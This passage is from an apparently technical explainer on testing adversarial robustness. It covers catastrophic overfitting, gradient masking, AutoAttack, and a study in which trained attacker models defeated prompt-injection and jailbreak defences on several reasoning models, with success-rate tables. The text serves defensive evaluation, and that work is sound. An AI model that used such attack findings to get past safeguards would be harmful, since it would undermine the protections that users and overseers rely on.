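| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

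The FGSM runs that finished took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, since both networks with 0% robust accuracy look normal on unattacked images. Testing with FGSM is misleading because the collapse can look like an improvement. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images at about the 13th pass through the data, while test accuracy under 10-step PGD fell sharply.

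In both failed runs, the attack changed nearly every pixel value by exactly 8 levels. This happens with a step of 8 from the original image, or a step of 16 from any starting point within 8 levels of it, because the attack then cuts the change back to 8. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network learned to resist only changes of that size. They found that when PGD fooled a collapsed network, more of its changes were of intermediate size. With a random start and a step of 10, about 62% of the values change by the full 8 levels and the rest by between 2 and 8, so the training examples are more varied.

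A small test can catch the collapse. After each pass, Wong and colleagues attack one batch of 128 training images with 5-step PGD and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. The attack takes 640 gradient computations, compared with 100,000 for one pass of FGSM training through CIFAR-10. Training images are enough for this test because the collapse ruins robust accuracy on them too, but they wouldn't reveal robust overfitting.

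The developer has to keep testing until training ends, because a short trial run can look fine when a longer one would fail. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed after about 30 passes through the training data, and a variant called Fast-FGSM collapsed at around pass 180.

Researchers still explain the collapse in different ways. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, attribute it to pixel values whose gradients are very small. FGSM moves these values as far as any others, so their remedy leaves them unchanged. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial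 Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. They repair collapsed networks by ordinary fine-tuning or by retraining some layers, and they also limit unusually large weights. Developers still need to run the PGD test, whichever remedy they use.

### When gradients hide the weakness

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't lead an attacker to the inputs that fool it, although such inputs exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training didn't rely on masking, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that weaker adversarial training can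 cause it, which is another reason to be suspicious of methods that use little compute.

Masking can arise from something as simple as the size of a network's output scores. With two classes, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\big(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $z_y$ and $z_{\text{other}}$ are the scores for the correct and incorrect class, and $p_y$ is the probability of the correct one. If the correct class leads by 5, then $1-p_y$ is about 0.007 and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change any of the network's decisions, but the lead becomes 500 and $1-p_y$ falls to about $10^{-217}$. Standard computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

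Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, avoid this with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 0 and −3 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/8. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −5/8.

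### What AutoAttack shows

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a form of DLR aimed at particular wrong classes. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. These are the results for three published networks at about 8/255:

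| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| A third defence | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

For the first network, the three attacks that use gradients agree to within half a point, and Square is the weakest, as expected. The second network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes its answers jump erratically and its gradients useless. FAB didn't fool it at all, while Square did better than every gradient attack. The third network would look extremely robust if you ran only the first attack, but another attack fooled it on every image.

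Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a one-step attack beats a many-step one, random changes fool the model when gradient attacks don't, a larger epsilon doesn't help the attacker, and some attacks fail even with no limit on the change. Catastrophic overfitting doesn't make one-step attacks beat many-step ones, because PGD, which takes many steps, succeeds where the one-step FGSM fails. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that a model can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs, so their absence doesn't prove that its robustness is real.

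Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. Even so, they call AutoAttack a minimal test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists the best known accuracy for each model beside its AutoAttack result, because another attack sometimes lowers the accuracy further.

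Running only the fastest part of AutoAttack can noticeably inflate a network's measured robustness. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), tested a network on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset. Its robust accuracy was 37.43% under APGD with cross-entropy and 31.28% under the targeted DLR version, which took five times as long. Their new attack gave 31.40% in about the same time as APGD with cross-entropy. An attack like this is useful during development, with the full AutoAttack kept for the final result.

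Developers can also check whether an attack has run for enough steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps, which shouldn't raise the success rate if the original number was enough. They also recommend plotting the success rate against epsilon. The attack should always succeed when epsilon is large enough. Expected robustness summarises these same measurements in one number.

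### Why a standard set of attacks isn't enough

To design an adaptive attack, a researcher assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, looks for the part most likely to fail, and revises the attack based on the results. AutoAttack computes its changes to the inputs against the finished network, but it doesn't adapt its strategy to an unusual defence.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences, almost all of which the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and most gave no protection. The developers had often taken an attack that defeated an earlier defence and reused it without adjusting it to their own. No single strategy worked against every defence, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be fully automated.

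They also found that combining a new defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the added component stops the training attack from finding good adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist them. A developer who adds anything to adversarial training should therefore compare the result with plain adversarial training, testing each model against the strongest attack available for it.

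### Fixed tests and trained attackers for language models

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, show how misleading fixed tests can be for language models. Activation consistency training (ACT) uses pairs of prompts. One is a clean prompt, and the other is the same prompt with an injection added or a harmful request rewritten as a jailbreak. ACT trains the model to have the same internal activations on both just before it starts to answer:

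$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{\ell,\,t} \big\| h_\theta(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t] - h_0(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t] \big\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the model being trained and of the original model, and $\ell$ runs over the layers. The tokens $t$ are those that both prompts share at the end, typically about six markers between the user's text and the model's reply. The rival method, BCT, instead trains the model to reproduce the answer and reasoning that the original model gave to the clean prompt. Both methods used 500 injected prompts for prompt injection and about 100 rewritten requests for jailbreaks, plus equal numbers of ordinary prompts.

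The researchers tested five reasoning models with fixed templates, then with a separate language model that they had trained to attack each defended model. These are the attack success rates for prompt injection on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions:

| Model | ACT, fixed | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, fixed | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
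| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42–43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96–100% | 3.1% | 98–100% |

The ranges reflect small differences between two tables in the paper. For Qwen3-8B, the trained attacker still succeeded more than half the time against ACT and almost always against BCT, although both methods seem to have nearly solved the problem on the fixed test. For GPT-OSS-20B, the method that does better on the fixed test does worse against the trained attacker.

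The columns aren't quite comparable, because the fixed figures are averages over single attempts, while the trained attacker had eight attempts at each example. The extra attempts explain only a little of the gap. If each attempt against Qwen3-8B with ACT had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 5.5% of the time, far below the trained attacker's 59.3%.

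A trained attacker isn't always stronger than a template, either. Against GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the trained attacker did no better in eight attempts than the templates did on average in one. A developer should run both tests and report the worse result.

ACT did much better against jailbreaks. The trained attacker could make up to 40 attempts at each harmful request and adjust them in response to the model's answers:

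| Model | Undefended, trained attacker | ACT, fixed | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, fixed | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2.4% | 14% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0.0% | 0% | 18.4% | 30% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 4.5% | 1% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 11.2% | 33% | 14.3% | 57% |

The jailbreak training also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points with ACT and 0.4 to 2.4 points with BCT. ACT's smallest drop was larger than BCT's largest, so Shah and colleagues understate the difference when they describe the two methods as roughly comparable on this test.

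In the injection results, BCT made Phi-4-reasoning more resistant to the trained attacker than ACT did, but the model's accuracy on a set of ordinary classification tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7% with BCT, compared with 66.8% with ACT. BCT's lower attack success rate is little use to someone who needs the model to do those tasks.

### How much 100 failed attacks can prove

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

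$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Shah and colleagues give an upper limit of 3.8% for Qwen3-8B with ACT, where no fixed jailbreak succeeded. Their limit is a little higher because they calculated it differently.

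A small success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

At the 3% rate that the first test couldn't rule out, it would be about 95%.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. If the tester tries 10 templates on 10 requests each, and each template either always works or never does, the 100 attempts are really only 10 trials. The upper limit is then about 26% instead of 3%. An attacker who learns from each reply, as in the jailbreak tests above, can do better than the second formula predicts. But if the 1% average comes from a model that always answers 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, repeating a request 100 times doesn't help the attacker.

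The 3% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a new strategy might succeed every time. Random testing is particularly likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it might find it quickly.

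### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| “Robust to this attack” | Results on held-out inputs under the named attack, with its limits, steps and number of attempts, plus clean performance of the same version |
| “Robust within this threat model” | All of the above, plus stronger and more varied attacks within the same limits (including AutoAttack for images) and a serious attempt to defeat the finished model by someone who knows how it works. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every permitted attack, and it covers only the inputs checked |
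| “Robust to new attacks” | All of the above, plus tests with several kinds of attack that the developer didn't use in training or in choosing settings, repeated as new attacks appear. This can support a claim about the kinds tested, but not about every future attack |
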